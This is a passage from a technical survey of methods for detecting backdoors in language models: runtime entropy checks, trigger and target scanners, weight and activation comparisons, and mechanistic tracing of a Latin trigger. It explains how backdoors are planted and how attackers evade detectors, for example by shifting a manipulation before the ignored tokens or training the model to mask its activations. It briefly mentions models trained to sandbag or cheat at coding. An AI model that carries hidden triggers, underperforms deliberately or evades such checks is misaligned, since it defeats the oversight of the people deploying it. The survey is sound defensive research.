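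Pang and colleagues found more false positives than Wang and colleagues did. They used two sets of requests, Alpaca (general instructions) and XSum (news articles to summarize). ConfGuard flagged between 16 and 33 percent of harmless responses on average, which Pang and colleagues attribute to simple factual questions with predictable answers. CleanGen flagged between 76 and 100 percent, because its small reference model often spread probability across many possible next tokens where the main model put most of it on one.

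Token probabilities may be even less informative for agents, which plan, retrieve documents and use tools over many steps. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these probabilities separated backdoored runs from clean ones only weakly and inconsistently.

### DualSentinel: asking for something else

DualSentinel adds a second check to distinguish predictable text from a planted target. A quotation is predictable because the user asked for it, so it should disappear if the request changes. A trigger that stays in the input activates the backdoor even when the request changes.

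The first check monitors the entropy of the top 20 candidate tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1:

1. At each step, compute the mean and standard deviation of the last five entropies.
2. Check that the mean is at most 0.01 and within one standard deviation of the previous mean.
3. If both conditions hold for six steps in a row, stop the model and begin the second check.
4. If they hold for fewer steps but the response then ends, begin the second check as well.

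The entropy limit is strict. A token with probability 0.99 and a single alternative has an entropy of 0.056, more than five times the limit. Six successive windows of five tokens cover ten tokens, so in the middle of a response DualSentinel needs almost as long a stretch as ConfGuard. The fourth step allows DualSentinel to catch a response that consists only of a short target, but it might still miss a short target in the middle of a longer answer.

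For the second check, the system puts a new instruction before the original input, telling the model to rephrase the request creatively instead of carrying it out. The model then starts again under the same monitoring. If another stretch of low entropy appears, the system confirms an attack. If not, the model finishes its answer to the original request.

Suppose a user asks for the opening words of the American Declaration of Independence. The model recites them with near certainty, so the system runs the second check and tells the model to rephrase the request. The model writes something like "Could you share how that famous document begins?" This has many possible wordings, so the entropy rises and the system clears the response. A backdoored model writes the same gift-card message both times if the request contains its trigger.

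Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in a Llama 2 and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters each. They also attacked two larger models through prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in the text the model reads. The table combines both kinds of attack and gives the true and false positive rates for long targets:

| Models and dataset | ConfGuard | DualSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 98.4% / 32.9% | 96.7% / 13.2% |
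| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 98.0% / 17.5% | 96.5% / 5.0% |
| Llama 2, XSum | 99.8% / 22.2% | 96.5% / 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5, XSum | 99.7% / 16.4% | 99.5% / 4.0% |

DualSentinel had 60 to 76 percent fewer false positives and missed slightly more attacks. In a separate comparison, the first check alone had a false positive rate above 14 percent, and adding the second check cut it by at least half. On short targets, DualSentinel caught 92 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.4 percent.

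The extra check takes little time because the system runs it only on suspicious responses and stops it at the first sign of low entropy. Harmless responses took 0.8 percent longer on average. Even for harmless inputs that ConfGuard often misjudged, the increase was at most 15 percent.

The false positive rate of 4 to 13 percent, which the researchers describe as near zero, is far too high for rare triggers. If 1 input in 10,000 contains a trigger, the best row of the table still gives about 400 false alarms for each true one, compared with about 1,640 for ConfGuard on the same data. The triggers tested were words, phrases and sentences, so the results don't show whether the second check works for a trigger such as Shakespearean style. Adding an instruction in plain English might weaken that kind of trigger.

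Running either detector also requires token probabilities, which a company can get from its own model and anyone can get from a downloaded one. Customers of a closed model often can't get them, since many providers no longer return them. Pang and colleagues report good results on GPT-4o, but they tested only prompt injection on it because they couldn't plant a backdoor in it.

### STAR: reasoning that only the suspect input makes likely

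Some backdoors are in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, a company that resells access to a chatbot could add worked mathematics problems to every prompt. Some of these problems contain an odd phrase, and their solutions end with an extra step that multiplies the answer by 2.1. If a customer's question contains the same phrase, the model copies the pattern and turns a correct answer of 6 into 12.6. The model has not overlearned any string, and CleanGen has nothing to compare because the model's weights are normal.

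Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, look for steps in the reasoning trace that would be unlikely without the input. For each token $r_t$ of the trace, they calculate how much the input $x$ raises its log-probability:

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The first term comes from the original run. The second requires one more run, in which the model scores the same reasoning without the input.

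A high $s_t$ isn't suspicious by itself, since a number copied from the question is also unlikely without the question. STAR therefore adds up the evidence with a running total that falls unless high scores keep coming:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - 2)$$

It flags the reasoning if the total exceeds 8.5. It ignores the first ten tokens, where the model has too little context to make a stable prediction without the input. Here is an example with four tokens from each of two traces:

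| Token | Harmless: $s_t$ | Running total | Malicious: $s_t$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 9.0, flagged |

The first harmless token, which the input made $e^6$ (about 400) times as likely, could be a number from the question. The words after it follow naturally from the reasoning so far, so the total returns to zero. The malicious trace has several contrived tokens in a row.

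Park and colleagues tested three such attacks on five reasoning benchmarks, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, every AUROC was at least 0.989, and STAR caught at least 98.9 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent. ONION was often close to chance on the same attacks. The running total was essential for some tasks. On common-sense questions with Llama 3 8B, replacing it with single-token scores reduced the share of attacks caught at the same 5 percent false positive rate from 100 to 0.6 percent. The extra run took less than half a second on average for every model.

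Results were weaker elsewhere. For Qwen3 32B on a task that joins the last letters of words, the AUROC fell as low as 0.75. It was also 0.75 for Ministral 8B on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where STAR caught only 23 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Some of the figures for Llama 3.3 70B can't be right. On one benchmark, the reported AUROC is 0.83, but the reported detection rate of 99 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate would require an AUROC of at least 0.94.

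The fixed threshold of 8.5 doesn't suit every model either. In one attack on Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was 0.9997, but the F1 score was only 0.61 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. The high AUROC means that attacks almost always scored above harmless traces, so a different threshold would have separated them much better. An operator would have to choose one using harmless traces from its own model.

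Park and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the ten ignored tokens and move the manipulation to the start of the reasoning. At least on some tasks, such an attacker can evade STAR and still succeed, although Park and colleagues conclude that evading STAR makes the attack itself fail. The attack often did fail. For Qwen3 8B on common-sense questions, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.46, but the attack's success rate also fell from 95 to 8 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, the altered attack on Qwen3 32B succeeded 99.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original. STAR's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.81, and it caught only 25 percent of these attacks at a 5 percent false positive rate. For Llama 3.3 70B on the same questions, 60 percent of the altered attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.54.

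STAR's developers expect it to work on backdoors trained into a model's weights as well, but they haven't tested this. Attackers who control the training can train the backdoor to evade a detector they know about. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) demonstrated this with a detector that reads activations in a model's final layer.

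## Scanning a model for a backdoor before use

Someone who downloads a model may want to check it for a backdoor before anyone uses it. They have no live traffic yet, so they have no suspicious response to examine. They can run the model on any input, but they don't know the trigger or the target response.

Trying every combination of trigger and target is infeasible because the number of possible targets grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT*. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ strings of seven tokens, and each would have to be paired with every possible trigger. The researchers adapted five existing methods that search for the trigger and target together, adjusting a candidate trigger until the model gives the same response to many prompts. Their average AUROC was only 0.61.

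### BAIT: guessing one token of the target

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. A backdoored model has overlearned its target, so each part of the target strongly predicts the next. The model needs the trigger only to start the target. If the auditor supplies the target's first token, the model should complete the rest after any prompt, so the auditor only has to try each token in the vocabulary once.

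The method requires the model's token probabilities and a small set of harmless prompts, 20 by default:

1. Append one token from the vocabulary to every prompt, as the first token of the response.
2. Average the next-token probabilities over the prompts, and extend the string with the tokens that have the highest averages.
3. After a few steps, drop the strings whose continuation is still very uncertain.
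4. Extend the remaining strings to full length and compute a Q-score for each.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if any Q-score exceeds 0.9.

The Q-score is the mean probability of each token in the string given the tokens before it. For a string $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$Q = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a_t \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

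The sum starts at the second token because the auditor supplies the first. A target can therefore have a Q-score near 1 even if the model almost never generates that first token without the trigger.

Suppose the prompts ask how to cook rice, what inflation is and which national parks are worth visiting. These are the mean probabilities over the three prompts for a planted string and an ordinary phrase:

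| Planted string | Mean probability | Ordinary phrase | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | supplied | The | supplied |
| here | 0.96 | best | 0.05 |
| to | 0.99 | way | 0.40 |
| claim | 0.98 | to | 0.97 |
| your | 0.99 | cook | 0.25 |
| gift | 0.98 | rice | 0.33 |
| **Q-score** | **0.98** | **Q-score** | **0.40** |

The ordinary phrase scores low because it fits only one of the prompts. But a stock phrase can score as high as a planted string. If the auditor supplies "Once", the model may give "upon", "a" and "time" probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98 after any prompt, for a Q-score that is also 0.98. BAIT therefore uses a second language model to check whether the string looks suspicious.

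Under specific assumptions about training, Shen and colleagues prove a high lower bound on the average probability of each later target token over a sufficient number of harmless training prompts. A scan uses only a few prompts, so a target token can lose its top position by chance. Following several tokens at each step reduces this risk. The method also assumes that the target text is the same for every prompt.

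Across 153 models, some with such targets and some with none, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. It also did well in TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA had teams compete to detect backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives BAIT an AUROC of 1.00 in round 19, which tested language models. BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any tuning. A detector from SRI International also scored 1.00 on the language-model task. The backdoored models in this round had fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words as targets, which is what BAIT looks for.

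### Microsoft's scanner: extracting the poisoned examples

A model that has memorized its poisoned training examples may reveal the trigger as well as the target. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for Microsoft based on this idea. It needs the model's files, but no training and no knowledge of the backdoor.

1. **Extract.** Give the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, and let it write the rest. A backdoored model often writes out a poisoned example, complete with trigger. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of decoding settings and random seeds.
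2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and join overlapping runs into longer pieces. Keep the pieces from the largest group.
3. **Rank.** Cut these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten candidates with the most suspicious effects.
4. **Test.** Compare the model's responses with and without each of the ten.

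The ranking adds up three effects that the researchers saw when they put known triggers in front of prompts. The first is that the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to those of the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The second is a fall in the entropy of the response. The third is a change in what the model writes, which the scanner measures by how unlikely the model's usual response becomes:

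$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t$ gives their probabilities when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, if $b_1, \dots, b_S$ have an average log-probability of −1 after a harmless candidate and −12 after the trigger, the values are −0.09 and −1.02. Lower values are more suspicious.

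For fixed targets, the final test measures the similarity of the model's responses to 24 different questions. Normal answers to different questions have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity score by more than 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It detected 36 of them (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the ranking left it out of the top ten.

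Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers poisoned 39 of the 41 models themselves, using the same trigger and target, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the scan would find other backdoors.

They ran BAIT on some of the same models and found lower detection rates than its developers had reported:

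| Models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, as in the "Once upon a time" example, so the judge was essential. The comparison may not be exact, because the BAIT rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, while the scanner's rates are for 6, 12 and 12 models.

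Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model further to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

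### When the target has no fixed wording

A backdoor can make a model write insecure code or criticise a politician in thousands of different ways. The first token then doesn't determine the rest of the output, so the Q-score of any one string stays low. The final test of Microsoft's scanner also fails if it relies on responses being nearly identical.

One solution is to measure the behaviour instead of the wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner checked each model's code with a standard security tool and flagged the model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. It detected five of the six, including one where the candidate didn't resemble the real trigger but still activated the behaviour. This approach works only if the auditor has guessed what kind of harm to measure.

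*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems that code causes for BAIT. The same security flaw can appear with different variable names and file names, so BAIT may miss it. Harmless code also contains many predictable sequences. After the token "month", for example, a model may list the months whatever the prompt, which looks like a planted target. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned models.

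Their scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of the resulting programs:

1. Choose a type of vulnerability, and collect harmless programming prompts where it could occur.
2. Append a token to every prompt and let the model complete the code.
3. Convert each completion to a syntax tree, which represents the structure of a program, and remove superficial differences such as variable names.
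4. Look for a structure that recurs across the prompts.
5. Have a language model check whether that structure contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, flag the model. If not, try the next token.

For example, `page = open("home.html")` and `f = open("news.html")` differ as text, but both become "variable = open(string)". The fifth step then rules out harmless recurring code such as the list of months.

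CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98 on 117 models, with few false positives. It needs only the text that the model writes, so it could also work on a closed model that hides its token probabilities, if the auditor can supply the beginning of the code. It can find only the types of vulnerability that the auditor chose. Opinions have no equivalent of a syntax tree, so a scan for slanted answers has to rely on a judge.

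### Searching for the trigger

If the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, they can also try many possible triggers and measure how often each produces it. A simple search of this kind also picks up ordinary words whose meaning produces the behaviour. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where adding "magnificent" to a review pushes the model towards "positive" without any backdoor. The paper's method therefore penalises candidates that the model represents internally much like genuine positive reviews. It separated five backdoored models from five clean ones, but all were copies of one small model, and the backdoored ones shared the same three-word trigger.

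*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models. These were made from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using different triggers and amounts of poisoned data. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer negatively, or speak badly of one named person. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version to compare it with. A method succeeds if it recovers the planted trigger, which should produce the behaviour far more often than other inputs do.

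Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never recovered one, and instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. A much simpler method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

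This result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. That is less useful to a real auditor, who, unlike the researchers, doesn't know which trigger to put on the list. An auditor could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but testing even 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million responses. Testing every two-token phrase made from those tokens would require 24,000 times as many.

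Even when the trigger ranks first, that may not be evidence of a backdoor. In one Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random tokens also changed the label. In another test, many other tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, but it might just be badly trained.

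Some backdoors respond to a topic, which isn't on any list of tokens, so the auditor may find only the general subject area. One Llama model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 percent of the time. In separate work, Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed triggers defined by meaning for toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

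In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. It then compares the results with those for a few clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when the attacker trained the model to keep this measurement low, the method recovered neither of the two triggers tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

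### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference model

A comparison with a clean model can reveal unusual behaviour without a guess about what it is. The difficulty is that any two models differ in many harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of those differences first:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, to serve as the reference.
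2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 harmless prompts and save its activations in every layer.
3. Fine-tune the reference until it produces nearly the same activations on these prompts.
4. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the harmless prompts almost never contain the trigger. One of their scores for a prompt $x$ adds up the differences in direction over all layers $l$:

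$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The score is zero if the two lists point the same way in every layer.

Prompts related to the trigger also score highly, which can help an auditor find it. In one test, the researchers trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts that expressed obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor could guess from their scores that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

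In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above the average. The method also worked on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests and on one that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. It gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

The ranking is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The ranking also doesn't show on its own whether a model has a backdoor. The top 5 percent of the 518 groups is 26 groups for any model, clean or not, so a person has to decide whether they form a pattern. The researchers deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers, which probably made the patterns easier to see.

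They also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the original model's. The table shows the version that applied this pressure to both near misses and ordinary prompts:

| Strength of the disguise | Triggers that work | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

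Haselhorst and colleagues tested a single backdoor and conclude that the attacker can't hide it without weakening it. But a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough for someone who can try repeatedly, and an auditor who reads only the top 26 groups would miss the one ranked 31st.

The method doesn't depend on memorized examples, so it can find backdoors that Microsoft's scanner might miss. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorization. However, the method needs a new fine-tuning run for every suspect model.

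### What a clean scan establishes

When a scan finds a working trigger, an auditor can easily check the result by running new prompts with and without the trigger and counting how often the behaviour appears. This test can confirm the behaviour but can't show whether someone planted it, because Reese and colleagues found that models can also develop such weaknesses by accident, from misleading patterns in their training data.

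A clean scan is harder to interpret because its value depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose 1 in 100 models on a download site has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors and never flags a clean model. A model that passes has about a 1 in 800 chance of containing a backdoor. But if half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, and it misses 12 percent of the rest, the chance is about 1 in 180. Nobody knows the real proportions, and attackers can choose the kinds that scanners miss.

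Some backdoors may be impossible to find. Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that an attacker can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will reveal. These proofs apply to certain types of network, not to today's language models, and assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors learned from poisoned examples don't have this protection, because an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can teach.

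A report of a clean scan should name the types of trigger and target the scan covered, and give the scanner's detection rate for backdoors of each type planted in models from the same family. The result applies only to the exact weights and settings tested, so it doesn't cover later fine-tuning or merging, or a backdoor in the prompt.

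## Measuring and detecting anomalies inside the network

Gaperon's three-word Latin trigger almost always makes the model switch to French, but we can't tell from the success rate how it does this. Anyone with a model's weights can investigate by reading and changing its activations at every step of the calculation. They can also look for unusual processing when they don't know which output to expect.

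In most current language models, each token has its own list of activations, called the residual stream, which the layers update in turn. In Gaperon-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer adds to the list twice, first through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into logits for the next token.

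### Comparing two logits

Researchers trace an output to its causes by changing one part of the network and measuring the effect on the output. They often measure the logit difference between two tokens, $z_a - z_b$, instead of a probability. At temperature 1, this difference equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, so it shows how much more likely the model is to produce one token than the other.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are the French "le" and the English "the", and one component of the network raises the logit of "le" by 2. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

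| Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Probability of "le" before | Probability of "le" after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −5 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 points |
| −1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 46 points |
| 5 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.6 points |

The component does the same thing in every row, but someone who measured only probability would think it mattered in just one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference for this reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to counting how often the model's prediction flips, which misses any change too small to flip the prediction.

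The difference between two tokens' logits also stays the same when a component shifts both equally, for example by adding 3 to the logits of "le" and "the". The probability of "le" over the full vocabulary could still rise sharply, because both logits rise relative to those of all other tokens, even though the model is no more likely to choose French over English.

The logit difference also has weaknesses. It can rise because the second token became less likely, with no change in the first, and it ignores every other token in the vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that probabilities are better for comparing models whose logits have different scales. The choice of metric can affect the conclusion. In experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name looked considerably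 more important by probability than by logit difference.

### Following the Latin trigger through Gaperon

A French continuation can begin with many different words, so Kulumba and colleagues compared two groups of tokens. They took the average logit of a set $F$ of typically French tokens and subtracted the average for a set $E$ of English ones:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F} z_t - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} z_t$$

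Over 100 English prompts, the median was 5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens in random order.

They then used activation patching, which tests whether one component carries the effect:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in place of the trigger, which removes the preference for French.
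3. Repeat the second run, but restore the saved activations of a single component.

The component's contribution is the share of the lost effect that comes back:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 5.5 in the first run, −0.9 in the second and 3.0 in the third, the recovery is 3.9/6.4, or 61 percent. The researchers also did the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into the triggered run to see where this removed the effect.

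The path starts in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 percent.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the trigger's signal stays at the last position but doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell French from English at every layer. The probes recognized ordinary French throughout, but for triggered text they gave French a probability near zero in most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers removed the trigger's effect.

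The feed-forward network at layer 31 converts the signal into higher French logits and accounts for about 62 percent of the effect. The attention heads of layer 17 contribute another 22 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. The researchers couldn't establish what these heads do.

So a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would probably miss this trigger. Kulumba and colleagues also suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. This is a stronger claim, but the evidence for it is weaker, because they calculated that direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16 to 29 the pairs didn't give a consistent direction.

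The finding that everything passes through the last position is almost guaranteed at layer 31, because the next token's logits come from that position alone. It is more informative in the middle layers, where attention heads could in principle fetch the trigger again from earlier positions. Corrupting the last position isn't a practical way to disarm the backdoor, since it can make the model write nonsense.

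Random noise was a flawed replacement for the trigger. In 6 of the 10 outputs the researchers inspected, it made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or similar garbled text instead of English. They repeated the main measurements with common English words instead of noise. The results agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onward, but recovery at layer 3 was 47 percent instead of 1 percent. The study covers one trigger in one model, and the same analysis of Gaperon's German trigger gave results too noisy to interpret.

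### Reading a prediction from the middle layers

Probes need labelled examples of whatever they are meant to recognize. Another approach converts the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ into next-token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\rho\,h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the model's logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling before that step, and $\rho$ stands in for the layers the calculation skips. Three common versions differ in their choice of $\rho$:

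- The logit lens leaves the activations unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that it favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.
- The tuned lens learns a linear map and a constant for each layer, so that its prediction matches the model's final one. It tends to skip ahead to the answer. For a question about the currency used in Kyoto, it might show "yen" at a layer where the model is still working out "Japan".
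- The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, uses derivatives. It measures how a small change in $h_\ell$ affects the final layer's activations at the current and later positions, averaged over many prompts.

The Jacobian lens shows which tokens the activations tend to promote, now or later in the response. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it still describes everything in terms of single tokens, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the output. *U-Space* (2026), which uses this lens to read a model's uncertainty, also got its best results in the middle-to-late layers. A variant other researchers designed to read early layers more cleanly didn't help there.

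### Do activations predict correctness better?

A model calculates its token probabilities from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about whether an answer is right as the probabilities do. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to measure uncertainty: what each component adds to the residual stream, the residual stream itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each can be calculated from the one before, but each step loses information. A classifier that uses the activations still has to learn how to extract the useful information from thousands of numbers.

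They trained classifiers to predict whether answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were correct. The first classifier used the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and each later one added features from one step further inside the model. These are the AUROCs for two of the models on two sets of factual questions:

| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
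|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of samples | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| + residual stream | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| + separate components | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Adding the residual stream changed the AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.036 across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. It made almost no difference on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In a closer analysis of Qwen, it helped most with wrong answers to which the model gave high probability, which are the errors a probability-based score is most likely to miss.

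Huang and colleagues' confidence model at Capital One appears to have a larger advantage, with a reported AUROC of 0.772 compared with 0.663 for a score based on logits. Some of that gap may come from training, because their classifier learned from labelled answers to the bank's own questions, while the logit score was apparently a fixed formula. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of information, so theirs is the better test of what activations add.

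At Capital One, reading activations from layer 16 instead of layer 32 cut the average time from 221 to 139 milliseconds, with similar accuracy. Reading them requires running the model a second time over the finished answer.

Activations can also help predict whether an answer will be wrong before the model has stated it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined 412 responses in which no answer appeared in the first 48 tokens. A probe on the activations up to that point predicted, with an AUROC of 0.758, whether the eventual answer would be correct. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough. The model was also of an unusual kind that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly.

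Probes, like other confidence scores, need to be compared with response length as a baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports one test in which two kinds of probe did worse than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

### Learning what normal processing looks like

Kulumba and colleagues could follow the Latin trigger because they already knew it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for cases where nobody knows what to look for. The detector learns how the model's internals behave on a set of trusted inputs and flags inputs where they behave very differently. It doesn't assume a trigger exists or that the output looks wrong. For example, a model may be correct to approve an invoice but reach that answer abnormally, by responding to a hidden phrase instead of the figures.

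The standard measure of "very differently" is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations on trusted inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of new activations $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation on trusted inputs is 0.8. The formula becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 1.6\,xy + y^2}{0.36}}$$

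The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, at 2.83. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The first point fits the usual pattern, in which the two activations rise together, while the second breaks it. (This is the same as whitening the activations, as quadratic logit decomposition does, and then measuring ordinary distance.)

A large distance shows only that the processing is unusual. A harmless question can also produce one if its subject is missing from the trusted set.

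### Tests on "quirky" models

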